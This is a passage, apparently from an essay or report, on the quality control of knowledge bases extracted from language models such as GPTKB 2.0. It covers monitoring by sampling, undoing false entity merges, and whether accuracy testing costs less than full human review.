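5. **Reversal.** The builders show that they can remove all facts from a bad source or model version, undo a merge, and notify users who have copied the data.

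Monitoring can use fairly small samples if it only has to detect large changes. Suppose people check 100 new facts each month and investigate if they find three or more errors. If the error rate is 1%, they will have a false alarm in 8% of months. If it rises to 5%, they have an 88% chance of noticing in the first month. They would usually miss a rise from 1% to 2%, which would take a much larger sample to detect.

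A merge can be undone only if the program stored enough information beforehand. GPTKB 2.0 keeps the original name next to the entity's identifier in every triple, so someone who finds a false merge can identify the triples that used the wrongly merged name. Its website also shows which candidates the model considered for a merge. Undoing a false merge would not recover facts that the program never collected about the second entity.

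### Does this cost as much as review?

For a small knowledge base, all this testing takes as much work as the review it is meant to replace. Supporting a claim of precision above 99% for ten types of fact takes 2,990 checks, or about 21 hours at 25 seconds each. A person could check all 5,000 facts in a small knowledge base in about 35 hours and would correct the errors along the way. Once the builders add tests of recall and downstream use, full review probably takes less work.

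The sample size needed to measure accuracy doesn't grow with the number of facts in a knowledge base. Checking all of GPTKB 2.0 would take about 139,000 hours even at 13 seconds per triple, or roughly 70 years of full-time work, but checking the same ten samples would still take 21 hours. An accuracy standard of 99.9% would raise this to about 208 hours, still a tiny fraction of the time needed for full review.

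The objection is stronger when there are many types of fact. GPTKB has 207,633 relations, and checking 299 triples for each would take 62 million checks, more than the number of triples it contains. Builders therefore have to sort similar relations into a manageable number of groups. An unreliable relation can then go unnoticed in a group that is accurate on average, so relations whose errors could cause serious harm need separate samples. Frequent model changes also add work, because each one requires new tests.

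If people rarely use a knowledge base, they may not need to measure its accuracy or decide when human review can stop. They can check the few facts behind an important answer when they need them, provided that each fact links to its source. These checks would not protect a program that acts on the facts by itself, and they would not reveal missing facts.
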